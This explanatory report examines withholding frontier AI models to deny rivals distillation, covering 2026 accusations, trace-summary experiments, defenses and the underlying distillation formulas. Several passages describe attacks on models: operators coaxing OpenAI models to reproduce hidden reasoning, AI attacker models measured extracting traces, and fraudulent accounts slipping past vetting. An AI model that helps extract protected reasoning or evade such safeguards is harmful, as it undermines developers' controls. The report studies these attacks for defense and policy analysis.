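# Keeping the strongest AI models internal to deny rivals capability extraction

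## What rivals can take from a public model, and the ways to withhold one

Withholding an AI model means not offering it to the general public after training. A company may withhold a model altogether, for some months, or from everyone except chosen customers. One reason is competition. Anyone who can query a model can save its answers and train another model on them, so a company that sells access to its best system also gives its rivals some of the means to catch up. Keeping the system in-house prevents this, but the company then has no sales from the model, and outsiders lose their best chance to learn what it can do and where it fails.

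### Models, weights and distillation

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Anthropic builds the Claude models, OpenAI the GPT models behind ChatGPT, and Google the Gemini models. Training such a model produces a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who has them can run the model. In April 2026, Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and once sat on OpenAI's board, told senators that the weights of a leading model probably take up several terabytes (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A thief who copied that file would get all of the model's capabilities without needing the research team, months of work, or tens or hundreds of millions of dollars it took to build, and could modify the model freely.

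Customers normally use a frontier model through an API (application programming interface). Their software sends requests to the company's servers, where the model stays, and receives the answers.

Those answers are still valuable to a competitor. Distillation trains one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In the simplest case, a developer collects the teacher's answers to a large set of questions or tasks. For each question, the training program measures how improbable the teacher's answer is under the student's current weights, then adjusts the weights to make it more probable. After enough examples, the student answers new questions of the same kind roughly as the teacher would. Good training data is a large part of what makes a model advanced, as Toner explained to the senators, and a strong teacher can produce it automatically and in bulk.

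A company can distill its own model more effectively than an outsider can. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* (2026), from an industry body concerned with frontier AI safety, notes that the company can also train the student on the teacher's internal activity, including the probabilities the teacher gives to different outputs. An outsider has only the outputs, and how much it gains depends partly on how many it collects and how much computing power it has for training.

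Developers routinely distill their own models. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models this way from larger Gemini models, and academics distill commercial models for research with little objection. The dispute is over adversarial distillation, which means distilling a competitor's model without permission. Follower labs, which are developers behind the frontier that can learn from the leader's model, have the most to gain from it.

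### What the companies reported in 2026

All three American companies complained early in the year. OpenAI warned US lawmakers that the Chinese company DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American labs, Computer Weekly reported. Google described a campaign against Gemini and blamed companies and researchers seeking a competitive edge, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks that clone their AI models*. Anthropic gave the fullest account in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accusing DeepSeek, Moonshot AI (the maker of the Kimi models) and MiniMax of running more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

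In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, whose AI lab makes the Qwen models, of illicitly extracting Claude's capabilities. Reuters saw the letter and reported on it in *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026), published by AsiaOne. Anthropic discussed Moonshot and DeepSeek again in a report on 10 September, and the Chinese financial news site 金融界 published the report's figures in *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). On 30 September OpenAI published *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, about activity it had first noticed at the start of July. Johnson (2026) gave figures for that campaign in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*.

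| Reported in 2026 | Accuser | Accused | Accounts | Volume | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Google | Companies and researchers | – | Over 100,000 requests | The Decoder |
| February | Anthropic | DeepSeek | – | Over 150,000 exchanges | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | Moonshot | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million exchanges | Anthropic |
| February | Anthropic | MiniMax | – | Over 13 million exchanges | Anthropic |
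| June | Anthropic | Alibaba | Almost 25,000 | Over 28.8 million exchanges, 22 April to 5 June | AsiaOne |
| September | Anthropic | Moonshot | 5,380 | Over 23 million exchanges, May to July | 金融界 |
| September | Anthropic | DeepSeek | – | Over 12.1 million exchanges in 14 days of July | 金融界 |
| September | OpenAI | Moonshot, for a "core cluster" | 4,000 on 24–25 July; 15,000 by 28 July | 16,000 prompts on 24–25 July | Johnson |

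DeepSeek's total for two weeks in July is about eighty times the total that Anthropic gave for it in February. Some of that rise may reflect better detection, and Anthropic put no dates on the earlier figure, so the growth rate is unknown. The volume per account is easier to interpret. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged roughly 26 exchanges per account per day, and the users whom OpenAI flagged on 24 and 25 July sent about four prompts each. A busy programmer could easily send more, so no single account need look odd. Anthropic therefore uses tools that detect coordination across large numbers of accounts.

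These counts come from the accusers. They measure the effort that went into extraction but don't show how much a student model learns from a million exchanges, which researchers have tested by experiment. The evidence about who was responsible also varies in quality. In February Anthropic said it had high confidence and cited evidence including matching internet addresses, request data that pointed to particular staff, and similar activity seen by other companies. OpenAI published no evidence for the link to Moonshot, told Johnson it was withholding details "for security reasons", and said it was unclear whether all the activity was related.

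In its September report, Anthropic also alleged that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed their customers' requests to Claude and presented the replies as the work of their own models, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data* (2026). If so, a rival can take finished work from a public model as well as training data.

### How the accused replied

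Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters, and it had not responded to the Chinese state newspaper Global Times when the newspaper published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Chen and Zhang quoted a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the charge an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Johnson asked Moonshot for comment and reported no reply.

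The Chinese government has been more forthcoming, largely because the US government joined the accusers. A White House memo in April alleged industrial-scale campaigns through tens of thousands of proxy accounts, the security association ASIS reported. In July the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to Chow's *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* (2026). Beijing answered that China's AI sector had progressed independently, according to The News International's *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology* (2026). Researchers outside government cited in Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) also objected that they saw no evidence for the claim, and some pointed to real technical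 innovations in Moonshot's model.

In September three US security agencies accused six companies of distilling models without permission: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. China's Ministry of Commerce replied on 9 September that the accusations had no basis in fact or law and that distillation is a neutral, widely used technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. The point about neutrality doesn't answer the complaint, since Anthropic and the agencies both accept that distillation is legitimate in itself and object to the lack of permission. The demand for evidence has more force, at least against accusers who publish little more than a name and a number.

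American sources also disagree about how much the copying matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) calls distillation the core of these companies' development strategy and infers this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. Five months earlier, Toner saw strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models, but she thought it unlikely that this was the main reason they keep up and found the size of its contribution unclear from public information. Her caution seems better justified, because a large campaign shows that a company badly wanted the data but not how far behind it would be without it.

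### Paying users who break the terms

Toner calls what the distillers do a contractual violation, whereas officials and companies tend to speak of attacks and theft. In her description, the distillers use models that are for sale, usually through the API, and the American companies judged that this use breached their terms of service because its purpose was to train competing products. According to OpenAI, the operators in its July case broke no encryption, compromised no database and gained no direct access to stored conversations, which fits Toner's description.

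The conduct still involved deception, because Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so the buyers it describes had to misstate who they were. Toner also leaves open a trade-secrets claim where distillation lets a developer recreate a competitor's training data. Distillation lets a developer shorten or skip some stages of building its own model, but it cannot copy a competitor's model in full. The developer still needs chips, staff and a training process that can use the data.

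Toner compared this with some cases of ordinary theft. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal communication channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. A US court convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google employee, of taking large volumes of confidential material, much of it about Google's AI chips. Hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to the leading labs.

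Withholding a model can limit distillation, but it doesn't prevent theft. A company can keep thieves out without losing sales. Distillation is harder to block because the rival collects the same outputs the company sells to everyone else. The company has to distinguish rivals from legitimate customers, and Toner warns that stricter filters will also block legitimate work. Withholding the model avoids this problem by leaving fewer customers, or none. But the model is still a file on a server that someone could steal, and the people who know how to build it can still change jobs.

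### Degrees of withholding

Between selling everything and selling nothing there are several intermediate positions. From most open to most closed:

1. Full public access. Any paying customer can use the strongest model and read its reasoning trace, the working that a model writes before its answer.
2. Public access with hidden reasoning. Customers use the same model, but the company conceals the trace or shows a summary. The Frontier Model Forum describes concealment as typical for models that reason in this way.
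3. A weaker public version. The company sells a smaller or less capable model and keeps the strongest one. A rival can then distill only what the weaker model is able to do.
4. Vetted access. The company sells the strongest model only to customers whose identity and purpose it has checked, as Anthropic has done with Claude Mythos.
5. Delayed release. The public gets the model in the end, some months after the company could first use it.
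6. Internal use only. The company's own staff and systems use the model and nobody else does. This is internal deployment with no release planned.

Publishing the weights would come before the first of these positions, since anyone could then run the model and keep it for good. From the third position onward, the company has a public-internal gap, which is the difference, in capability or in months, between its best internal model and its best public one.

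These options are ordered by how much access outsiders get, which is only a rough guide to how well each one protects the model. Companies combine them, for instance by selling a weaker version to everyone and the full model to vetted customers. A long delay may protect a model better than careless vetting.

Hiding the model's reasoning is probably the least secure of the restrictions, because the model still writes a reasoning trace for every customer query, and the only protection is keeping the customer from seeing it. The July campaign against OpenAI targeted these traces, and Anthropic reported a similar attempt by Moonshot in February.

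Vetting customers protects a model only if the checks catch false applicants. Anthropic found that these applicants most often came in through its educational accounts, security research programs and startup offers, and it has since tightened verification there. Security researchers are also among the customers a company would most want to admit to a restricted model, so its checks have to catch impostors who apply as security researchers.

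Delaying a model's release postpones copying but does not prevent it, and a rival that is ready to copy is set back by almost exactly the length of the delay. Anthropic released a new model while it was watching MiniMax's campaign, and within 24 hours MiniMax had redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model.

### Motives for withholding

Fear of copying is one of several reasons a company might withhold a model. It may worry about misuse, such as customers seeking help with a cyberattack, or it may not have finished the safety work needed to know how the model behaves. The model may cost too much to run, since large models need more computing power per answer and a company short of chips may prefer to use them elsewhere. The company may also want the model for its own research. Toner told the senators that frontier companies increasingly automate their own work with their own models,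 some of them unreleased. A public model would give rivals the same help even if they never trained on its output. According to the three agencies, MiniMax used Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code for its internal software development.

The motives for withholding a model call for different measures and lapse at different times. A filter that blocks dangerous requests may deal with misuse, but it will let through requests for ordinary program code, which distillers often want. Hiding the model's reasoning may slow a distiller but won't hinder a criminal who only needs the answer. Computing cost stops being a reason to withhold the model once the developer has enough chips, and unfinished safety work stops being one once the tests are complete. The risk of copying remains a reason until rivals have matched the model by other means. The wish for a research lead could last as long as the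 competition does.

Companies have some reason to blur the distinction between preventing misuse and preventing copying, since protecting the public makes a better announcement than protecting market share. The two aims are also connected. Anthropic argues that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the original model's safeguards, so copying spreads dangerous abilities without the protections, and the Frontier Model Forum takes a similar view. If they are right, a measure against copying also reduces misuse. Still, not every restriction should be credited to both motives, because a company that withholds a model over misuse has not shown that it fears distillation or that withholding the model would stop it.

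On 10 June 2026, Anthropic wrote its letter accusing Alibaba of the largest distillation campaign it had seen. Two days later, the US Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's latest Mythos and Fable models, and the company disabled access to them worldwide. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence users in China and other countries of concern would use the models, though the timing makes it easy to mistake the restriction for a response to copying.

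## How much capability leaks through access, and how much withholding stops

A rival with access to a frontier model can always collect its final answers and can usually collect summaries of its reasoning. If the company's protections fail, the rival can also collect the exact reasoning traces. If a student model trained on this material gains most from the traces, the company can sell its best model and hide the traces. But if the student gains most from the answers and summaries, the company can keep the capability from rivals only by withholding the model.

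### What answers alone give away

For some tasks, the answer itself shows most of the work needed to produce it. The steps of a mathematical proof are what a student model would need to learn from. A programming agent's output is a long series of edits, commands and requests to other software, and customers can't use the product without them. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, argue from such cases that a company can't protect a model by removing detail from its answers. A researcher who wants a proof and a rival who wants training data may send the same request, so leaving out steps would harm both.

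Very short answers are useful to distillers too. Wildeford and Bearman, in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, describe distillers who have a model clean and score their existing datasets or rank pairs of responses. The rankings can be used as feedback in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts a task many times and the training program adjusts its weights to make the better attempts more likely. DeepSeek in effect used Claude as a grader for this kind of training, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns*. Hiding the model's reasoning does very little to prevent this use, because a grade can be a single number.

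OpenAI tried to cover these uses in revised usage policies that took effect on 20 November 2026. The policies forbid customers who are building a competing model from using OpenAI's models to write, grade, rank or select training data, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). The distillers were already breaking the older terms, so the new wording probably helps mostly by giving OpenAI clearer grounds for closing accounts.

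Wildeford and Bearman call adding another model's outputs to one's own training data a research challenge, because the new data can interact unpredictably with the rest and sometimes doesn't improve the resulting model.

### Summaries compared with full traces

A reasoning trace includes information that never reaches the final answer, so the Frontier Model Forum lists traces as a prime target for distillers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show customers summaries of the traces instead. In November 2026 OpenAI reported an experiment on how much this affects a student model.

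OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes the experiment, and 日本時事新聞 reproduced the figures. The teacher, a model in the class of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI trained two students from the same starting model, one on the summaries that a customer would see and the other on the full traces. It then gave both a light round of reinforcement learning and two cybersecurity tests, including ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browser components.

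| Test | Stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After | 30.6% | 38.4% |

The student model trained on full traces won all four comparisons. OpenAI drew the safety lesson that large numbers of full traces, even from permitted work, can teach a student skills beyond the original tasks.

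The summaries were still valuable, and a rival limited to them would have ended up with a usable model. After reinforcement learning, the student trained on summaries reached 73% of the other student's score on ExploitBench and 80% on SEC-bench Pro. Part of its score must come from the starting model and the reinforcement learning, so these percentages don't measure how much of the teacher's skill the summaries carry.

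The extra training also reduced the full-trace student's relative lead on both benchmarks. On SEC-bench Pro, its score went from almost nine times the other student's to only a quarter higher. On ExploitBench, the ratio fell slightly, although the gap grew from 6.4 to 9.8 percentage points.

All of these scores come from the most generous setting, which let each student use about 520,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) for reasoning. With a limit of about 16,000 tokens, the result on ExploitBench reversed after reinforcement learning, and the summary student scored 18.0% to the trace student's 13.6%. A likely explanation is that a student that has learned to reason at length does badly when it has to stop early. A rival that wants a quick, cheap model may therefore lose little by having only the summaries. OpenAI still concluded that protecting traces limits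 the transfer of capability, and it plans to test other students and training methods.

Anthropic found a similar gap in ordinary programming. Students trained on full traces from Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing faults in real software, while those trained on summaries scored 71.8%, according to 许 in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. Across the two companies' experiments, training only on summaries lowered students' final scores by 11% to 27%, at least when OpenAI's students could reason at length. Both companies sell models with hidden reasoning and would benefit from showing that hiding it works, so the modest effect they found is more believable.

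### How well companies hide the traces

The operators OpenAI disrupted over the summer had found a way to make its models reproduce protected reasoning, and the company has since added several defenses. It trains its models to recognize and refuse requests for their reasoning. Separate AI classifiers check the models' inputs and outputs, including instructions sent to outside tools, which could also reveal reasoning. The API ties each piece of reasoning to the conversation that produced it and discards the reasoning if someone alters an earlier message.

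To measure the improvement, OpenAI set six AI models to work as attackers. They could change tactics in response to the target's replies, and they had only the information that an outside customer would have. 日本時事新聞 gave the average success rates:

| Reasoning the attackers tried to extract | GPT-6 Astra, launch defenses | GPT-6.2 Astra, updated defenses |
|---|---|---|
| From an earlier request | 54.0% | 0.2% |
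| From the current request | 22.9% | 0.9% |

The improvement is very large, though the test can't separate the effect of the new defenses from that of the newer model. An operation the size of July's, with 16,000 prompts in two days, would get about 8,600 traces at a success rate of 54.0% and 32 at 0.2%. But at 0.9%, a million attempts would still produce about 9,000 traces. The remaining protection depends on closing accounts before they can make that many attempts, and OpenAI reports acting against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Human attackers may also think of approaches that the six models missed.

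Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that new methods cut the data harvested by real distillers by around 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports that this figure refers to the number of reasoning tokens extracted, so it doesn't cover ordinary answers. A company can also count only the extraction it recognizes, so the total would miss a distiller using an unfamiliar method.

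These defenses put some burden on honest customers. Anthropic says its classifiers block fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but OpenAI's document gives no comparable figure. If a developer's software shortens or edits a conversation, OpenAI's system may discard the later reasoning. The model then has to reason again, which costs more and sometimes gives worse results. Hidden reasoning also makes it harder for outsiders to notice when an automated process goes wrong, and O'Shei (2026) raises this objection to the whole approach in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*.

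Concealment also has limits. Even if OpenAI's defenses worked every time, a rival would still have the summaries and the answers. Training on those alone would lower the student's score from 36.0% to 26.2% in OpenAI's own ExploitBench comparison.

### Why further training weakens the defenses

Researchers have usually tested a defense by distilling a student from the protected teacher and measuring the student immediately. A real rival would probably train the student further, since developers commonly follow distillation with reinforcement learning and sometimes repeat the cycle. Javaheri and colleagues therefore measured students after both stages. Some defenses that looked effective after distillation made almost no difference after reinforcement learning. Students trained on material available to any customer ended up performing about as well as students trained on the full hidden traces.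 The result held with an open model as the teacher and with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini.

In these experiments, distillation widened the range of problems that a student model could solve at least once in many attempts, and reinforcement learning then made it solve them reliably. The distillation material only has to get the student to try the right kind of approach some of the time, because reinforcement learning rewards the attempts that work and removes many of the errors. This is why moderately damaged material can still produce a student with no loss of capability.

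The same thing happened to antidistillation sampling, a defense that tries to make a teacher's output harmful to learn from. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next token according to the probability of each possible token. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) introduced a way to shift those probabilities toward tokens that would make a student worse, using a stand-in student to estimate the harm. In the original tests, on two sets of mathematics problems, students of the protected teacher did significantly worse than students of an equally accurate teacher that wrote in the ordinary way.

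Javaheri and colleagues tested this defense at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. All three harmed the student at first, but after reinforcement learning, students from the two milder settings almost caught up with a student of the unprotected teacher. The harm lasted only at the strongest setting, where the teacher was so bad that nobody would pay for it. The researchers think even the 10% loss would probably be too much for a commercial product.

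Javaheri and colleagues' results seem to conflict with OpenAI's, since the full-trace student in OpenAI's experiment kept a clear lead after reinforcement learning. Differences between the experiments could explain this. The students that Javaheri and colleagues put through both stages had at most 3 billion weights, far fewer than a competitive commercial model, and the tests covered only mathematics. OpenAI used a frontier teacher and harder practical tasks, but its reinforcement learning was light and it tested only one way of using the summaries. Neither experiment shows what happens when a well-funded lab gives a large student extensive further training. A company should probably plan for the worse result, because a rival can spend far more on that training than OpenAI did.

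This strengthens the case for withholding the model rather than filtering its outputs. Withholding leaves a rival no outputs to collect. A filter only lowers their quality, and later training can make up for a moderate loss. A filter strong enough to cause a loss that training couldn't make up would spoil the product for paying customers.

Filtering works better on a narrow subject that most customers don't need. Anthropic sells access to Claude Fable 5 but in effect withholds one capability, because safeguards stop the model from answering certain cybersecurity questions. These safeguards reportedly frustrated a rival that wanted to use Fable 5 to improve its own model's hacking ability. Companies also look for patterns across many requests, but Javaheri and colleagues read the public reports as showing that companies mostly detect them after the data has gone.

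One result from the experiments counts against withholding. In almost every model the researchers tried, reinforcement learning alone raised accuracy more than distillation alone. Using both worked best, so access to a teacher helped, but a rival without one could still make a good deal of progress. It would need more computing power, because reinforcement learning uses more than any other part of a model's later training. Chinese labs have less computing power available. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that put the American share of the world's high-end AI computing capacity at about 74% and China's at 14%. Withholding should therefore slow a follower most while it is short of chips.

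### How many months a hold buys

Suppose a follower normally matches the best public model L months after its release. The leader finishes a new model and holds it back for H months. If the follower can't start learning from the model until then, and afterward needs its usual L months, it catches up L + H months after the leader finished:

lag behind the internal model ≈ L + H

Chinese models have trailed American frontier models by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. If an American company finishes a model in January and releases it at once, a Chinese follower with that lag matches it in August. If the company holds the model for three months, the release moves to April and the match to November, ten months after the company finished it. A six-month hold moves the release to July and the match to the following February, thirteen months after completion.

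On these assumptions, three months of withholding lengthens the lead by 43% and six months by 86%. Seven months is an average over several years and many models, so the result for any particular model could be quite different. Companies also spend some time testing a finished model before they sell it, so the true lag behind their internal models was probably already longer than seven months. A deliberate hold adds to that lag.

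### Why the lag may change

The formula underestimates the follower by assuming it makes no progress until the release. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) expects that ending distillation would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress. He attributes the efficiency of DeepSeek's R1 model mainly to a change in reinforcement learning, and he credits Moonshot's work on swarms of cooperating AI agents to the company's own research. A follower that innovates like this can shrink L during the hold.

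If the follower learned nothing from the leader's models, it would match the new model seven months after the leader finished it, whatever the release date, and the hold would gain the leader nothing. A simple formula for intermediate cases multiplies H by d, the follower's dependence on the newest public model, so that the lag behind the internal model is L + dH. Setting d to 0 gives the no-learning case, and setting it to 1 gives the original formula.

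| Follower's dependence (d) | Lag behind internal model, 3-month hold | Lag behind internal model, 6-month hold | Lag behind public model, 6-month hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 months | 7 months | 1 month |
| 0.5 | 8.5 months | 10 months | 4 months |
| 1 | 10 months | 13 months | 7 months |

The value of d is unknown. Just Security notes that outsiders can hardly measure how much a distillation campaign improves a model, and that the gain probably varies with the capability and with the distilling lab's skill at using the data. Fedasiuk's examples suggest that d is well below 1, as does Toner's doubt that distillation is the main reason Chinese companies keep up. If they are right, L + H overstates what withholding achieves, possibly by a wide margin.

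The last column of the table shows that withholding can make the follower appear to be catching up to anyone who compares only public models, even as it falls further behind. With d at 0.5, a six-month hold leaves the follower three months further behind the leader's best model than before, but its lag in public models falls from seven months to four. If the hold were long enough and the follower depended little on the leader, the follower would even have the best model on the market.

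A hold can also set the follower back by more than H months. During the hold, the follower has to learn from an older, weaker model, so its training data is worse and L may grow. It also can't use the new model in its own research. Wildeford and Bearman expect this kind of loss to compound, because better coding agents help a lab produce training data, build its systems and run experiments for the next model. If each generation starts from a weaker position as a result, each new hold could put the follower further behind, and d in the formula would be greater than 1. This is plausible for a lab that relies heavily on American models, but no measurements show that it happens.

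A competitor can end the hold early. If one company withholds its model for six months and another begins selling an equally good one after two, distillers will turn to the second company's model. H is then effectively two months, and a follower with a constant lag of seven months ends up nine months behind instead of thirteen. 许 reported that Anthropic gave a similar warning about its technical defenses, saying that attackers can move to a less protected model and one company's efforts may come to nothing. The withholding company can also shorten the hold itself by selling a smaller model that learned from the withheld one and has some of its capability.

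### What a follower can still do

Even a company that never sells its model only delays a follower. H then has no end, so the formula no longer gives a date, but the follower keeps improving its own models and may reach the same capability without access to the leader's model.

While a developer keeps its strongest model internal, a rival lab can still distill the developer's older frontier models and those of other companies, which remain on sale. The answers that distillers have already collected also remain useful, and a lab can combine them with its own reinforcement learning.

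More computing power would make a follower less dependent on a teacher model, and Chinese labs have several ways to get it. Just Security describes labs that used American computing capacity through cloud services in third countries, or physically carried their training data to computing clusters in Southeast Asia. In February a senior US official said the government believed DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. Labs may also be able to buy chips legally. In January the Trump administration relaxed its presumption against licensing certain advanced chips for Chinese commercial buyers and moved to case-by-case review. If a follower obtains enough chips, withholding loses much of its effect, even if the company applies it strictly.

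Withholding also makes theft more attractive. American companies have invested heavily in cybersecurity and in programs against disloyal insiders to protect their weights, but distillation gets around those protections (CNAS, 2026). A rival can't distill a model it has no access to, so it would have to breach those protections to get a withheld one. The longer the company plans to hold the model, the more a rival gains by stealing it. If a follower always lags releases by seven months, stealing the weights of a newly finished model would gain it about seven months if the company had been about to release the model, and about thirteen if the company had planned to hold it for six months.

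## Large models kept back as teachers for smaller released ones

A company that keeps its best model off the market can still profit from it by using it to train smaller models and selling those. But rivals can then try to extract whatever the smaller models learned from the large one.

### How a company distills its own model

The teacher and the student read the same text. At each position, each model gives a score to every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities for the next token:

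p(i) = exp(z(i) / T) / Σ exp(z(j) / T)

Here z(i) is the score of token i, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is the temperature. At T = 1 the formula gives the model's ordinary probabilities. A higher temperature flattens them, so unlikely tokens get a larger share of the probability. Training brings the student's predictions closer to both the teacher's predictions and the real text.

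The usual measure of distance goes back to *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), which combined two terms in a weighted average:

loss = (1 − λ) × CE + λ × T² × KL

CE is the cross-entropy on the true token, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the student gave it. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p(teacher) × ln(p(teacher) / p(student)), with both sets of probabilities taken at temperature T. It is zero when the student matches the teacher exactly. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the teacher influences training. Raising the temperature shrinks the teacher's corrections by a factor of about T², so the formula multiplies them by T² to compensate.

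For example, a text continues "The cat slept on the" with "sofa", and the vocabulary has three words. The teacher scores the three vocabulary words 4, 2 and 0, and the student scores them 2, 1 and 1.

| | sofa | floor | moon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, T = 1 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| Student, T = 1 | 57.6% | 21.2% | 21.2% |
| Teacher, T = 2 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| Student, T = 2 | 45.2% | 27.4% | 27.4% |

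The cross-entropy is −ln 0.576, or 0.551. The divergence at T = 2 is 0.129, which becomes 0.517 after multiplying by 4. With λ at 0.5 the loss is 0.534.

The cross-entropy term pushes the student's scores for "floor" and "moon" down equally, because the true word shows only that both were wrong. The teacher's term pushes "moon" down about six times as hard as "floor", because the teacher rates "floor" as a reasonable guess. One popular but disputed explanation of why distillation works is that these ratios between wrong answers carry much of what the teacher has learned.

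Developers often simplify the formula. Google trained the smaller models in its open-weight Gemma 2 family (2024) to match the teacher's probabilities and left out the term for the true token.

### What the owner sees and a customer does not

A customer who sends the teacher the same half-sentence gets back one word. Training on many such words pushes the student, on average, in the same direction as training on the teacher's full probabilities at T = 1, so the customer's disadvantage comes mostly from noise. In the example, the teacher would write "moon" about once in 63 tries. A customer would need hundreds of paid requests to estimate that probability well, and would have to do the same at every other position in the text, while the owner can read all the probabilities from a single pass.

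The owner doesn't need to keep all of the teacher's token probabilities. Ghita and Desai (2026), in *Effective Teacher Support for Reasoning Distillation*, distilled Qwen3 models using only the teacher's most probable tokens. Students trained on 0.01% of the vocabulary, about 15 tokens for Qwen3, did no worse on a broad knowledge and reasoning test than students trained on the full distribution. A Nemotron model needed 0.1%, because with less it failed to mark the end of its reasoning. These results suggest that an API that returned even a dozen or so probabilities with each token would give away much of the owner's advantage.

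An owner can also have the student write its own answer and the teacher give probabilities for every token, so that the student is corrected on the mistakes it actually makes. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes using this method, called on-policy distillation, on a student that had lost some useful habits in earlier training. The teacher supplied its 64 most probable tokens at each position, and the student recovered 81% of what it had lost across six benchmarks. The practice questions contained no translation, code or text extraction, so the recovery came from the teacher's probabilities rather than from examples of those tasks. A customer could ask the teacher to grade or correct an answer, but a text-only API wouldn't return probabilities for text written by the customer's own student.

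On-policy distillation has its own weaknesses. *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) found that as the student's attempt gets longer, the teacher's confidence falls and its probabilities become less informative. The choice of loss can also keep the student from learning facts. In experiments with invented facts, *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) used a reversed form of the divergence, which weights each token by the student's probability instead of the teacher's. The student followed the procedure perfectly but looked up the wrong numbers. With the ordinary form, the student learned the facts from the same teacher. The reversed form probably failed because it gives almost no weight to a correct answer if the student assigns it a probability near zero.

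The owner also has the teacher's hidden reasoning. Google Cloud's *Gemini Distillation Service*, which is in early access, trains Gemini 2.5 Flash on the answers and "raw thoughts" of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google can therefore sell a student model trained on the full traces while showing API customers only summaries. None of these experiments compared an owner and a customer distilling the same frontier teacher, so the size of the owner's advantage with such a teacher is unknown.

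### When a stronger teacher stops helping

The largest model isn't always the best teacher. Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, trained students and teachers at Apple with between 143 million and 12.6 billion weights. They measured each model by its average cross-entropy on ordinary text, where lower is better, and fitted a formula that predicted the student's result to within about 1%:

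E(student) = E(teacher) + G

G = E(teacher)^(−c₀) × [1 + (E(teacher) / (d × E(alone)))^(1/f)]^(−c₁f) × (A/N^α + B/D^β)^γ

E is cross-entropy, and E(alone) is the cross-entropy the student would have reached by ordinary training without a teacher. N is the number of weights in the student, and D is the number of tokens it trains on. G is the gap that remains because the student imitates the teacher imperfectly. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments.

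A better teacher lowers the first term of the formula but raises G, because its predictions are harder to imitate. The improvement outweighs the added difficulty up to some point, beyond which a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. A student with more weights or more training data can benefit from a stronger teacher before reaching that point.

*Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023) proposed that a student's size determines the best size of teacher. Busbridge and colleagues later found that a teacher's size matters only through its effect on the teacher's cross-entropy, so a small teacher trained for longer can teach as well as a larger one. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) reported that teachers smaller and less trained than the student could still improve it, and that strengthening a teacher sometimes made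 the student worse.

All of this concerns pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from general text. Later training may work differently. *Ministral 3* (2026), a report on small models from the French company Mistral, says that Mistral Small 3.1 produced better students in pretraining than the much stronger Mistral Medium 3, but that students benefited from the stronger Medium 3.1 in later training. Much of current models' skill at reasoning and programming comes from later training, so a very strong teacher may be worth keeping even if it is a poor choice for pretraining.

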